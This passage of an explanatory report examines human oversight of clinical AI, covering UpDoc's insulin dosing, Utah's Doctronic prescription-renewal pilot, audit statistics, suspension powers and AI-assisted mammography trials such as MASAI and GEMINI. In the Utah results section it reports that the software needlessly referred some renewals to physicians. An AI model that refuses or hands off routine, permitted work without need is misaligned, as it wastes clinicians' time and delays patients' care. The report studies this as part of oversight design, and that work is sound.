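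KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes the framework as voluntary, with no requirements for physicians or developers, although the AMA says the framework's questions will guide the association's work on liability, licensing and regulation. A clinic could answer all four questions carefully and still not know how much evidence justifies moving from A2 to A3. US authorities have approached that problem very differently in two cases.

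### UpDoc: insulin doses within a clinician's plan

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc, the diabetes app, on 23 December 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how clinicians delegate authority to the app. For each patient, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking, and the app replies with instructions without a clinician approving each new dose.

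The company's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), describes further limits. The app caps how much the dose can change at one time. If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan covers, the app may change the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app always locks. It doesn't diagnose the cause.

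The law firm Steptoe points out that a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The same data and plan always produce the same dose. The clinician has therefore delegated the dosing to a rule she configured, which is much easier to justify than delegating it to a language model. The language model could still cause harm, for example by recording a spoken glucose reading of 115 as 150, because the algorithm would then calculate the dose from the wrong number.

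The evidence behind the clearance is also narrow. The "Clinical Studies" section of the FDA's decision summary contains only the words "Not applicable". The agency reviewed UpDoc's software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, and judged it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator. Digital Health Insights connects UpDoc to the 2023 trial of a voice-based insulin adviser described earlier, which found benefits for patients. That trial is better evidence than the clearance that the approach works. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* notes that the public record supports a narrower claim than the company made at launch, when it described a broad clinical AI platform.

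UpDoc shows why it matters that assessors assign levels consistently. One assessor could rate its insulin dosing A3 because clinicians don't authorise each dose, while another could rate it A1 because the app only gives instructions and the patient injects the insulin. A3 seems the better rating, since many patients can't tell whether a dose is wrong and will follow the instruction.

### Doctronic: prescription renewals in Utah

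Doctronic's software has more discretion. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which the software can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*. Patients verify their identity, choose a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, and answer questions about side effects and changes in their health. The software then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

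State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived the requirements, and it agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. It has examined the app with the fixed dosing rule but has so far left Doctronic's more open-ended system to Utah.

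Reports disagree about how many cases physicians must review before the software may act alone. Fortune (2026) gave the number as the first 250 renewals in each medication category, followed by a 10% sample. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also reported 250 in each class. But Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company whose account refers to the contract's language, describes three phases with no separate count for each class:

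1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. For the rest of the 12 months, there is a monthly review.

The *JAMA Health Forum* article also gives 250 patients, and Drug Topics (2026) gives 250 requests. The figure of 250 per class is therefore probably a mistake, and it makes the review sound much more thorough than it is. With 192 drugs, 250 patients would average about 1.3 per drug, so physicians might never see how the software handles some drugs before it starts renewing them on its own.

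#### Results

In May, Utah's Department of Commerce released results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, for instance because the patient needed a laboratory test. Physicians considered the referral justified in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

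Of every 100 requests, the software recommended about 72 renewals, and physicians disagreed with six or seven of them. It referred the other 28 requests to physicians, about nine of them needlessly. The needless referrals waste physicians' time, but the disputed renewals matter more because at A3 they would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

A physician who disagreed with the software might have wanted a recent blood test that another physician would have done without, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Interpreting the 9% requires knowing how often two physicians disagree about the same renewal, and how much harm the disputed renewals could have done. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the data come from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample. The state has started an independent review. The results are a reasonable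 basis for continuing to test the software, but they are weak support for letting it act alone.

#### Criticism and present status

Utah's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it, warned that the pilot put residents at risk, and asked the state to suspend it. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the physicians and other clinicians in charge of licensing felt blindsided. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That addressed concerns about immediate danger but not about the later phases.

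In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. Other critics worry that people with substance use disorders could manipulate the software, or that it could miss a subtle sign or a drug interaction. Drug Topics reports that even in the later phases, the prescription will name a Doctronic physician as the prescriber, although the software will have made the decision. This physician could easily become a liability sink, held liable for the software's mistakes.

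Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. As of October 2026, physicians still had to approve every renewal, so the software was operating at A2. Fortune had reported in January that tens of thousands of patients might use it in the first year.

The state has since changed how it sets up such pilots. On 5 October, Nolla Health began offering AI-generated prescriptions, including first-time prescriptions, for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews them weekly, after the software has sent them. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

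Nolla met with the licensing board before Utah approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Two other companies with new pilots need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight. Utah is also bringing in third-party evaluators, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

### What 250 clean cases can prove

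Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. The software could still be making errors in about 1.2% of renewals, which is the 95% upper bound on its error rate. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

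If physicians review 250 cases and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%. The true rate could be far lower, but software that made a mistake in 1.2% of renewals would have about a one in 20 chance of getting through the review without an error. At that rate, it would make about 240 mistakes in 20,000 renewals. Physicians would have to review about 3,000 cases without finding an error to lower the bound to 0.1%. Even one error would raise the bound considerably.

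| Cases reviewed | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before prescriptions go out) | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 250 (Doctronic, phase one) | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, phases one and two) | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

These figures are optimistic, partly because they include cases the software refers to physicians, which can't reveal wrongful renewals. If the software refers 28% of 250 patients, it recommends renewal for only about 180. Even if none of those renewals is found to be wrongful, the true rate of wrongful renewals could still be about 1.7%.

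The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles, so finding no errors in 250 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 2.4%.

An average error rate can hide a high error rate on a dangerous drug. If 2% of requests are for a particular blood thinner, physicians who review 250 requests will see about five for that drug. Even if all five are free of errors, the true error rate for that drug could plausibly be as high as 45%. This is a good reason to count each class of drugs separately, or at least the drugs that can do the most harm. The press wrongly believed that Utah was counting each class separately.

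The right number of cases depends on how much harm an error could do. An upper bound of 3% on the error rate might be acceptable for an acne cream whose most likely side effects are redness and dryness, but it would not be for a blood thinner. A fixed number of cases, such as 250, makes sense only if someone has first chosen a tolerable error rate and calculated the number from it.

Staged review lets a clinic give the software some authority before reviewing 3,000 cases. In Doctronic's second phase, physicians will still look at every decision, so the evidence will keep growing while patients get their tablets sooner. But an error in that phase reaches the patient before a physician sees it. This risk is tolerable when the harm develops slowly and a physician reads the decision within days, but much less so for a drug interaction that could cause bleeding the same week.

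### Audits after release

In the last stage, physicians check only a sample of decisions. This lets them estimate the error rate and takes much less of their time than reviewing everything, but it can't stop errors outside the sample.

The number of cases audited matters more than the percentage. Suppose that a clinic's software issues 2,000 renewals a month and physicians audit a random 10%, or 200. If the error rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, a month's audit has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A clinic with 200 renewals a month would audit 20 and have an 18% chance. In the larger clinic, about 20 patients would receive a wrongful renewal that month, and physicians wouldn't review about 18 of those renewals.

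Even if the error rate is still 0.1%, a sample of 200 cases has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, so a single error in the audit doesn't prove that anything has changed. If the error is minor, it is probably sensible to audit several hundred more cases immediately, before deciding whether to withdraw the software's authority.

Auditors need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, but they can also choose extra cases where mistakes are more likely or more harmful, such as patients who take many medicines. They should keep the two groups separate when calculating the rate. Auditing cases that the software passed to physicians is also useful, because it shows whether the software is starting to pass on too many and losing the savings.

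Incidents can reveal problems that a small sample may miss. The University of York's *Handling change during operation*, part of its guidance on AI safety, says that a hospital should recognise when a handover between the AI and its staff has led to an incident or a near miss, and review what this means for its safety case. A pharmacist who queries a strange prescription renewal may notice a problem months before it shows up in the audit.

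### Drift and model updates

Evidence about software goes out of date even if nobody changes the software. Drift is a change in the software's performance caused by changes in the patients, the records or medical practice. A new guideline might recommend against a drug that the software still renews, or a clinic might start serving older patients with more illnesses. In Utah, patients could also learn which answers lead to a renewal and stop mentioning their side effects, which the old review of 250 patients would not show.

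Updates can cause more sudden changes. For UpDoc, the FDA cleared a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes the company may make without a new application. The company may, for example, adjust the default glucose target, raise the maximum dose a clinician can configure, add newly approved insulins or translate the app into Spanish. Every modified version must pass all the automated tests, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety needs a new application.

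This works well for a fixed dosing rule, because engineers can specify the correct dose for each test. It works less well for a language model, where an update meant to improve one kind of answer can change others that nobody thought to test.

A partial solution is to run the new version on cases that physicians have already reviewed. If it makes the same decision in 2,960 of 3,000 old renewals, physicians can concentrate on the 40 that changed. But the old records contain answers to the old version's questions, and the new version might ask different ones or phrase them worse. After a substantial update, the software should therefore return to A2 for a while, so that physicians can approve its decisions on new patients. A developer that updates its model every month may never collect enough cases to leave A2, which is a good reason to update medical software less often.

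The AMA supports a similar rule for the AI tools that health insurers use to review claims. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that the association will advocate an audit whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly, and a comprehensive review every year. The same triggers would make sense for software that treats patients.

### Who may suspend the software

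Liu and Liu propose controls for withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. UpDoc locks and withholds advice after an unexpected symptom. A clinic could downgrade Doctronic's software from A3 to A2 by making every renewal wait for a physician again. Suspension would stop the renewals. Permission applies to a task and an action, so withdrawing only part of it is also possible, as when Utah removed two drugs and left the others.

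In Utah, the licensing board had the most medical knowledge but no power to stop the pilot. It could apparently only ask for a suspension, and the office that had arranged the pilot decided against one. The office may have been right, since physicians were approving every renewal, but an office that wants its pilot to succeed is poorly placed to judge whether it has failed.

The developer usually has the best data and can switch the software off fastest, but it loses money when it does. A clinician may notice a problem first, but sees only a few patients. Suspending the software should therefore be easier than restarting it. Any clinician or pharmacist should be able to stop the software's decision for a particular patient. A named senior clinician should be able to return a whole task to A2 immediately, without the developer's consent. Only someone independent of the developer should be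 able to restore the software's authority, and only on the basis of new evidence.

It helps to agree on the triggers before anything goes wrong. They might include one serious injury, an error rate above the limit in an enlarged audit, a missed audit, or an update the developer didn't announce. Without such rules, people are likely to argue about whether each error was serious enough, and those who depend on the savings have an incentive to say it wasn't.

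Staff also have to be able to take over from the software. The York guidance recommends simulations and dry runs so that they can practise the procedures for hazardous situations. Practice won't help if the clinic has saved money by employing fewer physicians and nobody is free to do the renewals. Suspending the software would then leave patients without their medicines, so whoever has the authority to suspend it would have good reason to hesitate.

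## Dividing cases between the AI and clinicians

A clinic that lets software decide only some patients' cases needs a routing rule to determine which cases the software may decide, which need one clinician, and which need two clinicians. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the general idea as giving each part of a task to whichever partner is best at it.

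A clinic can sort cases by a risk score, have the software hand a case to a clinician when the clinician is more likely to be right, or ask for a second human opinion only when the clinician and the software disagree. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where European programmes can drop one of their two human readings and still have a person look at every woman's images.

### Sorting by risk score

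The software scores every examination for how suspicious it looks. Cut-offs that people set beforehand divide the examinations into bands, and each examination gets two, one or no human readings, depending on its band.

The following example is invented. A programme screens 10,000 women and could organise the reading in three ways:

| Arrangement | Human readings | Readings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read all 10,000 examinations | 20,000 | None |
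| One radiologist reads the 9,000 with the lowest scores, and two read the other 1,000 | 11,000 | 45% |
| The AI alone clears the lowest 5,000, one radiologist reads the next 4,000, and two read the top 1,000 | 6,000 | 70% |

Suppose that the lowest 5,000 examinations contain two cancers, and that a single reader would have found one of them. If the AI clears these examinations, the programme saves 5,000 readings but misses the cancer that the reader would have found. The other cancer doesn't count against the AI, because the reader would have missed it too. These numbers are plausible, since radiologists in PRAIM, the German study, found one cancer for about every 7,700 examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

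The value of the exchange depends partly on what the radiologists do instead. If they used 4,000 of the saved readings to give the middle band a second look and found two more cancers there, the women as a group would be better off. If the programme employed fewer radiologists instead, one woman would learn of her cancer later and no other woman would have hers found sooner. The AI also spares some healthy women worry and further tests, since a reader might have recalled 25 of them from the lowest band.

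If a programme of 10,000 women found two cancers in 5,000 examinations, the true average per 5,000 could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 7 (the 95% confidence interval). A programme therefore needs results from far more than 10,000 women before it can reliably estimate how many cancers a cut-off would miss.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested an arrangement much like the one in the table's second row. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

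In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI in this trial was assistive because at least one radiologist read every examination.

Besides sorting the cases, the software gave the radiologists information to use in reading them. They could see the score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images themselves. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

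Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. These totals are slightly higher than the rule alone would produce, apparently because they include consensus meetings. A programme that keeps one reader for every examination can't cut its readings by much more than half, so MASAI came close to the limit.

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group (6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women), even though the AI group had fewer readings. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765.

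Finding more cancers at screening is only useful if at least some of them would otherwise have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

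The investigators had decided beforehand to accept the new arrangement if the upper limit for any increase in interval cancers was at most 20%, and it was just within that margin at 18%. The result makes it unlikely that halving the readings caused a large increase. It doesn't show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both. The difference in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards (about 82 versus 93, as implied by the rates).

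Many of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner is still a benefit if earlier treatment is easier. But some might never have caused symptoms, and finding those is overdiagnosis. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive form of early, non-invasive cancer, which is reassuring, but low-grade tumours (100 compared with 67) made up most of the increase in invasive cancers.

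MASAI also can't show which part of the arrangement produced the results. The investigators wanted the scores to make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more alert when reading high-risk images. A hospital that used the scores only to drop second readings, without showing radiologists the scores or the marks, might not get the same results.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* adds that the trial tested one AI system on one type of machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Some evidence suggests that the benefits extend beyond Sweden. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Danish screening with AI found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, up from 7.0, while the reading workload fell by 33.5%.

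### Clearing cases without a human reader

The idea of leaving some mammograms to software alone predates MASAI's results. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study in which Dembrower and colleagues applied software to old mammograms from 547 Swedish women with breast cancer and 6,817 without. They assigned women with scores below a cut-off to a "no radiologist" stream. They concluded that software alone could read many women's mammograms without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found, and could perhaps halve the workload.

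A Spanish trial called AITIC has since tested this prospectively. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* summarises the results for 31,301 women. The software classified the low-risk examinations as normal by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or seven more recalls per 1,000 women.

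AITIC is a particularly useful comparison because it used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, a registry entry from before the results, describes a plan for radiologists to read only examinations scoring above 7. If the trial kept to that plan, nobody in AITIC's AI arm read the kind of examination that one radiologist read in MASAI's lowest band.

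But *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, an account by the developer, ScreenPoint Medical, explains that every examination in AITIC went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone. This is a sensible way to test autonomous AI, since the researchers could see which cancers the double readers found among the examinations that the AI had cleared. It also means that the trial doesn't show how radiologists would behave if the low-risk examinations were removed from their worklists.

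The higher total doesn't prove that clearing the low-risk examinations was harmless either, because radiologists with AI support may have found enough extra cancers among the riskier examinations to outweigh those the AI cleared by mistake. Anyone deciding whether to drop the human reading needs to know how many cancers were in the cleared group, including those that appear in the following years.

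The benefit also depended on the type of image. Allegretto reports that detection and recall both rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which combines several X-rays into a three-dimensional picture. Workload fell by a similar amount with both.

### Deferring when a clinician would do better

Risk sorting gives more human attention to patients who are more likely to be ill. But the software might be very good at recognising some obvious cancers, in which case a clinician would add little. Deferral instead assigns cases based on how much a clinician would improve the decision. In its simplest form, the AI hands a case to the clinician if the clinician is more likely to be right.

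That version treats all mistakes as equally bad and the clinician's time as free. A better version compares expected losses, meaning the harm of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability. For a given case:

- Expected loss if the AI decides = (probability that it misses a cancer × harm of a missed cancer) + (probability that it recalls a healthy woman × harm of an unnecessary recall)
- Expected loss if a clinician decides = the same sum with the clinician's probabilities + the cost of the clinician's time

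The AI should defer to a clinician if its own expected loss is larger than the expected loss from deferring. The components of each loss must be in the same unit before they can be added. For a screening programme, the natural unit is one reading by a radiologist.

Suppose that in the invented programme a missed cancer is as bad as losing 3,000 readings, and an unnecessary recall is as bad as losing 20. An examination in the lowest band has a 2 in 5,000 chance of containing a cancer, so if the AI clears it, the expected loss is 0.0004 × 3,000, or 1.2 readings. A radiologist would miss half of these cancers, which gives a loss of 0.6, and would wrongly recall 25 in 5,000 women, which adds 0.1. The reading itself adds 1, for a total of 1.7. The AI should decide because its expected loss is lower.

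If an examination in the middle band has a 1% chance of cancer, the AI would also pass it as normal, with an expected loss of 30. If a radiologist would miss 30% of such cancers and wrongly recall 5% of the women, the expected loss from deferring is 9 + 1 + 1, or 11, so the AI should defer to the radiologist.

The result for the lowest band depends on how people weigh a missed cancer against a radiologist's time. If a missed cancer is as bad as losing 10,000 readings, the AI's expected loss rises to 4 and the radiologist's to only 3.1, so a radiologist should read the examination. The two losses are equal if a missed cancer is as bad as losing 5,500 readings. The value of a radiologist's time also varies. When there is a long queue, a radiologist who reads a low-risk mammogram delays someone else's diagnosis, so the AI should defer less often.

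Estimating the probabilities is harder than calculating with them. Software can learn them from past cases where researchers know the AI's conclusion, the clinicians' conclusions and whether the patient was ill. In 2018, the computer scientists Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to hand a case to a person, taking into account how that person is likely to decide.

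Google DeepMind's paper *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) presented CoDoC, a medical system that learns when to rely on an existing AI tool and when to defer to a clinician. Compared with double reading in a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems, so the benefit depends on the tool.

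These were hypothetical scenarios using existing, anonymised data. The clinicians had made their decisions in ordinary practice, without knowing that software had flagged a case as difficult. Knowing this might make them more careful or more inclined to recall patients. MASAI and AITIC both used fixed cut-offs, so their results don't validate learned deferral.

MASAI gives a reason not to let software decide cases simply because its score is extreme. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with extra-high scores, even though their instructions favoured recall. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the radiologist's final decision was important for keeping false alarms low. A well-designed deferral rule would probably send these women's examinations to a radiologist too, because a radiologist can prevent many unnecessary recalls.

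The clinician's probabilities also depend on the clinician. A model that learned from experienced breast radiologists might defer a case to a trainee who is less accurate than the AI. Clinics could estimate each reader's accuracy separately, but few readers see enough cancers for a reliable estimate. It's probably more practical to send deferred cases only to people with suitable experience.

### A second opinion only when they disagree

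Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose what they call the rule of disagreement. The physician in charge first makes a diagnosis without the AI, and the AI then makes its own. If the two diagnoses agree, nothing more has to happen. If the AI contradicts the physician, a second physician has to give an opinion. The rule doesn't need a risk score or an estimate of anyone's accuracy.

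Their reasons concern responsibility more than accuracy. When two doctors disagree, each can explain how she weighed the evidence, and one may persuade the other. An AI system can't take part in such a discussion. A physician who defers to it can't properly explain the diagnosis, and one who overrules it can't show where it went wrong. In either case, she must justify the outcome.

Kempt and Nagel compare this to getting a second opinion from a colleague with an excellent record, who disagrees with you and dies immediately afterwards. They think you couldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis and would have to ask someone else, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

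One could object that a good record is a reason to take an opinion seriously, even if its source can't explain it. Kempt and Nagel reply that accuracy can only decide a disagreement in favour of one side, which isn't the same as resolving it. The distinction is fair, but their rule also relies on the AI's record, because it counts the AI's agreement with the physician as confirming evidence even though the AI still gives no reasons. The rule is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a disagreement is a sign that either the physician or the AI has made a mistake, and asking a second physician is a reasonable way to find out which.

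#### How the rule works in screening

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) simulated two versions of the rule. The study, known as GEMINI, ran software called Mia alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Radiologists couldn't see Mia's results while they made their routine decisions, so the first reader's opinion was independent, as Kempt and Nagel require.

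In the more cautious version, the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first reader not to recall the woman. This would have reduced the workload by 37% and the recall rate by 12.2%, without missing any of the 106 cancers that routine screening found. In the other version, which is closer to Kempt and Nagel's, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, including on a recall. With a different threshold for the AI, this would have reduced the workload by 44% but missed one cancer.

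There is also prospective evidence that AI can serve as a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. According to the review, this result should not be averaged with MASAI's, because the studies addressed different questions.

The rule saves much less where hospitals don't already use two readers. A physician has to diagnose every case first, so the rule can only save the work of a second opinion. Korea's national breast screening programme uses single reading, so the rule would add work there whenever the AI disagreed with the physician. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) reports an average disagreement rate of 6.5% for a chest X-ray tool in clinical use.

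Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that their rule gives up some of AI's efficiency and does nothing to relieve a shortage of doctors. They make an exception for places without doctors, where they think the need for some diagnosis outweighs concerns about responsibility.

#### Errors that the clinician and the AI share

The rule's main weakness is that agreement ends the process even when the clinician and the AI are both wrong. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, the clinician misses 20 of them, and the AI misses 10. If their errors are independent, both will miss about two patients (20% of 10), and the rule will send the clinician's other 18 misses to a second physician. But if the clinician also misses all 10 patients the AI misses, those 10 will go home with a wrong diagnosis that two opinions appear to confirm, even though the AI is just as accurate as in the first case.

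The AI and the clinician will probably make some of the same mistakes. A faint tumour is hard for anyone to see, and a fact missing from the record is missing for both. Software that learned from doctors' diagnoses may also have learned their mistakes. The overlap gets worse if the clinician sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion, because when the two agree, the clinician may just be repeating the AI.

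The evidence from Aberdeen is encouraging on this point. After routine screening had cleared the women, the AI flagged 1,345 of them for another look, and radiologists found 11 more cancers. Human readers evidently share errors with each other too, and the AI didn't share all of them. The first reader and the AI didn't both miss any of the 106 cancers that routine screening detected, at least at the threshold in the cautious version. But with only 106 cancers, the true share that both would miss could still be as high as 2.8%, by the same calculation as for Doctronic's 250 renewals. De Vries and colleagues also don't yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count the cancers that everyone missed.

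A clinic could have a second physician reread a random sample of the cases where clinician and AI agreed. But if shared errors occur in two of every 10,000 cases, an audit of 1,000 will usually find none. Screening programmes can learn more by later checking a cancer registry for women they had cleared, as in the MASAI trial. Where no such registry exists, a clinic using this rule may never learn how often the clinician and the AI are both wrong.

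### Unusual patients and groups the AI serves less well

All these rules assume that the AI can assess the case. In Aberdeen, Mia's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of the examinations that reached it. The 37% saving applies only to the other examinations, so the saving across all of them is about 33%. In MASAI, the software gave no score for only 0.7% of examinations, and radiologists read those as usual. By default, a case without an AI result should get at least the human attention it would have had before the AI was introduced.

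Cases are more dangerous when the AI scores them confidently despite having little data on similar patients. The deferral calculation doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates the probability of a mistake from similar past cases, and there are hardly any. Clinics can reduce the risk by listing beforehand the types of patients who go to a clinician whatever their score. For mammograms, the list might include women with implants or earlier breast surgery until there is good evidence that the AI is accurate for them.

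Clinicians should certainly review the examinations of women who report symptoms. In MASAI's AI group, radiologists recalled 169 women because of symptoms they had reported, about 15% of all recalls. Software that analyses only the images does not receive this information. If it cleared a woman's examination without a clinician's review, her report of a lump might never reach anyone who could act on it.

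A way of dividing cases can also improve average results while doing worse on a particular disease. Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers of most types with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can look subtle on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23. Hernström and colleagues mention that an earlier Spanish study found the same pattern in small numbers, while another study did not support the idea that these cancers get lower scores. Whether they do is worth checking before radiologists in a programme stop reading low-scoring examinations.

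The same problem can affect groups of patients. In the invented programme, dropping 5,000 readings meant missing one cancer. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 women belong to a group for whom the AI is less accurate, and that the missed cancer is in this group. Dropping the readings for these 500 women then misses one cancer, and dropping the other 4,500 misses none. If a radiologist read the 500 women's examinations, the programme could find the cancer and still keep 90% of the saving.

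Before a programme can send an affected group's cases to clinicians, it has to identify the group. MASAI's data can't show differences by race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics don't routinely collect that information, for privacy reasons, although up to 35% of the women the trial targeted have an immigrant background. A programme could ask women to volunteer this information, or compare results by characteristics it already records, such as age and breast density. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density. Sending a group's cases to clinicians only helps if the clinicians are more accurate for that group than the AI is.

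### The cases left to clinicians

Routing leaves radiologists with a harder mix of examinations. If 60 of the 10,000 women in the invented programme have cancer, a radiologist who reads everything sees 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Once the AI clears 5,000 examinations and misses two cancers, the other 5,000 contain 58, or almost 12 per 1,000. They also contain more of the ambiguous images that take time and lead to consensus meetings, so the share of time saved will be smaller than the share of examinations cleared.

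It isn't clear how this affects radiologists. They might concentrate better when cancers are less rare, or tire sooner without easy cases in between. Trainees could find it harder to learn what a normal breast looks like. De Vries and colleagues point out that their simulations assume a change in workload doesn't affect how well radiologists read scans, an assumption that only a trial of the actual arrangement can test.

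Comparing error rates before and after the change can also mislead managers. A radiologist who misses 20% of cancers would miss about 1.2 per 1,000 examinations under the old arrangement and 2.3 per 1,000 under the new one, without having become any worse at her job. An employer or court that looked only at the second figure would blame her for an increase that occurred because the AI took the easy cases.

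The number of cases that reach clinicians can also change unexpectedly. Mia flagged 14.6% of examinations in Aberdeen, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of a software update on the mammography machines. The developer had recommended recalibrating Mia, but there wasn't time. A coding error in an old computer system also kept images from 4,992 women, more than a quarter of those attending, from reaching the AI. Routine double reading covered them, but only because the study hadn't removed any radiologists.

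## Whether a clinician's review catches the AI's errors

Most of the arrangements described so far rely on a clinician to correct the software when it is wrong. Radiologists confirm "normal" tags, physicians approve Doctronic's renewals, and deferral rules send doubtful cases to a person. The review improves accuracy only if the clinician corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overruling its correct outputs.

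Suppose the AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a fraction c of its errors and overrules a fraction w of its correct outputs. The review then changes the share of correct decisions by ec − (1 − e)w, which is positive only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overrule a correct one. If it is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 999 times as likely. The doctor in the earlier example, who removed 5 errors and added about 100, was only 50 times as likely.

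The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they often aren't. Even when a missed error does far more harm than a mistaken override, the reviewer still has to be able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch the AI's errors, a reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the AI, enough time, competence in the task, and the authority to override the AI. The reviewer also needs to encounter errors often enough to stay alert.

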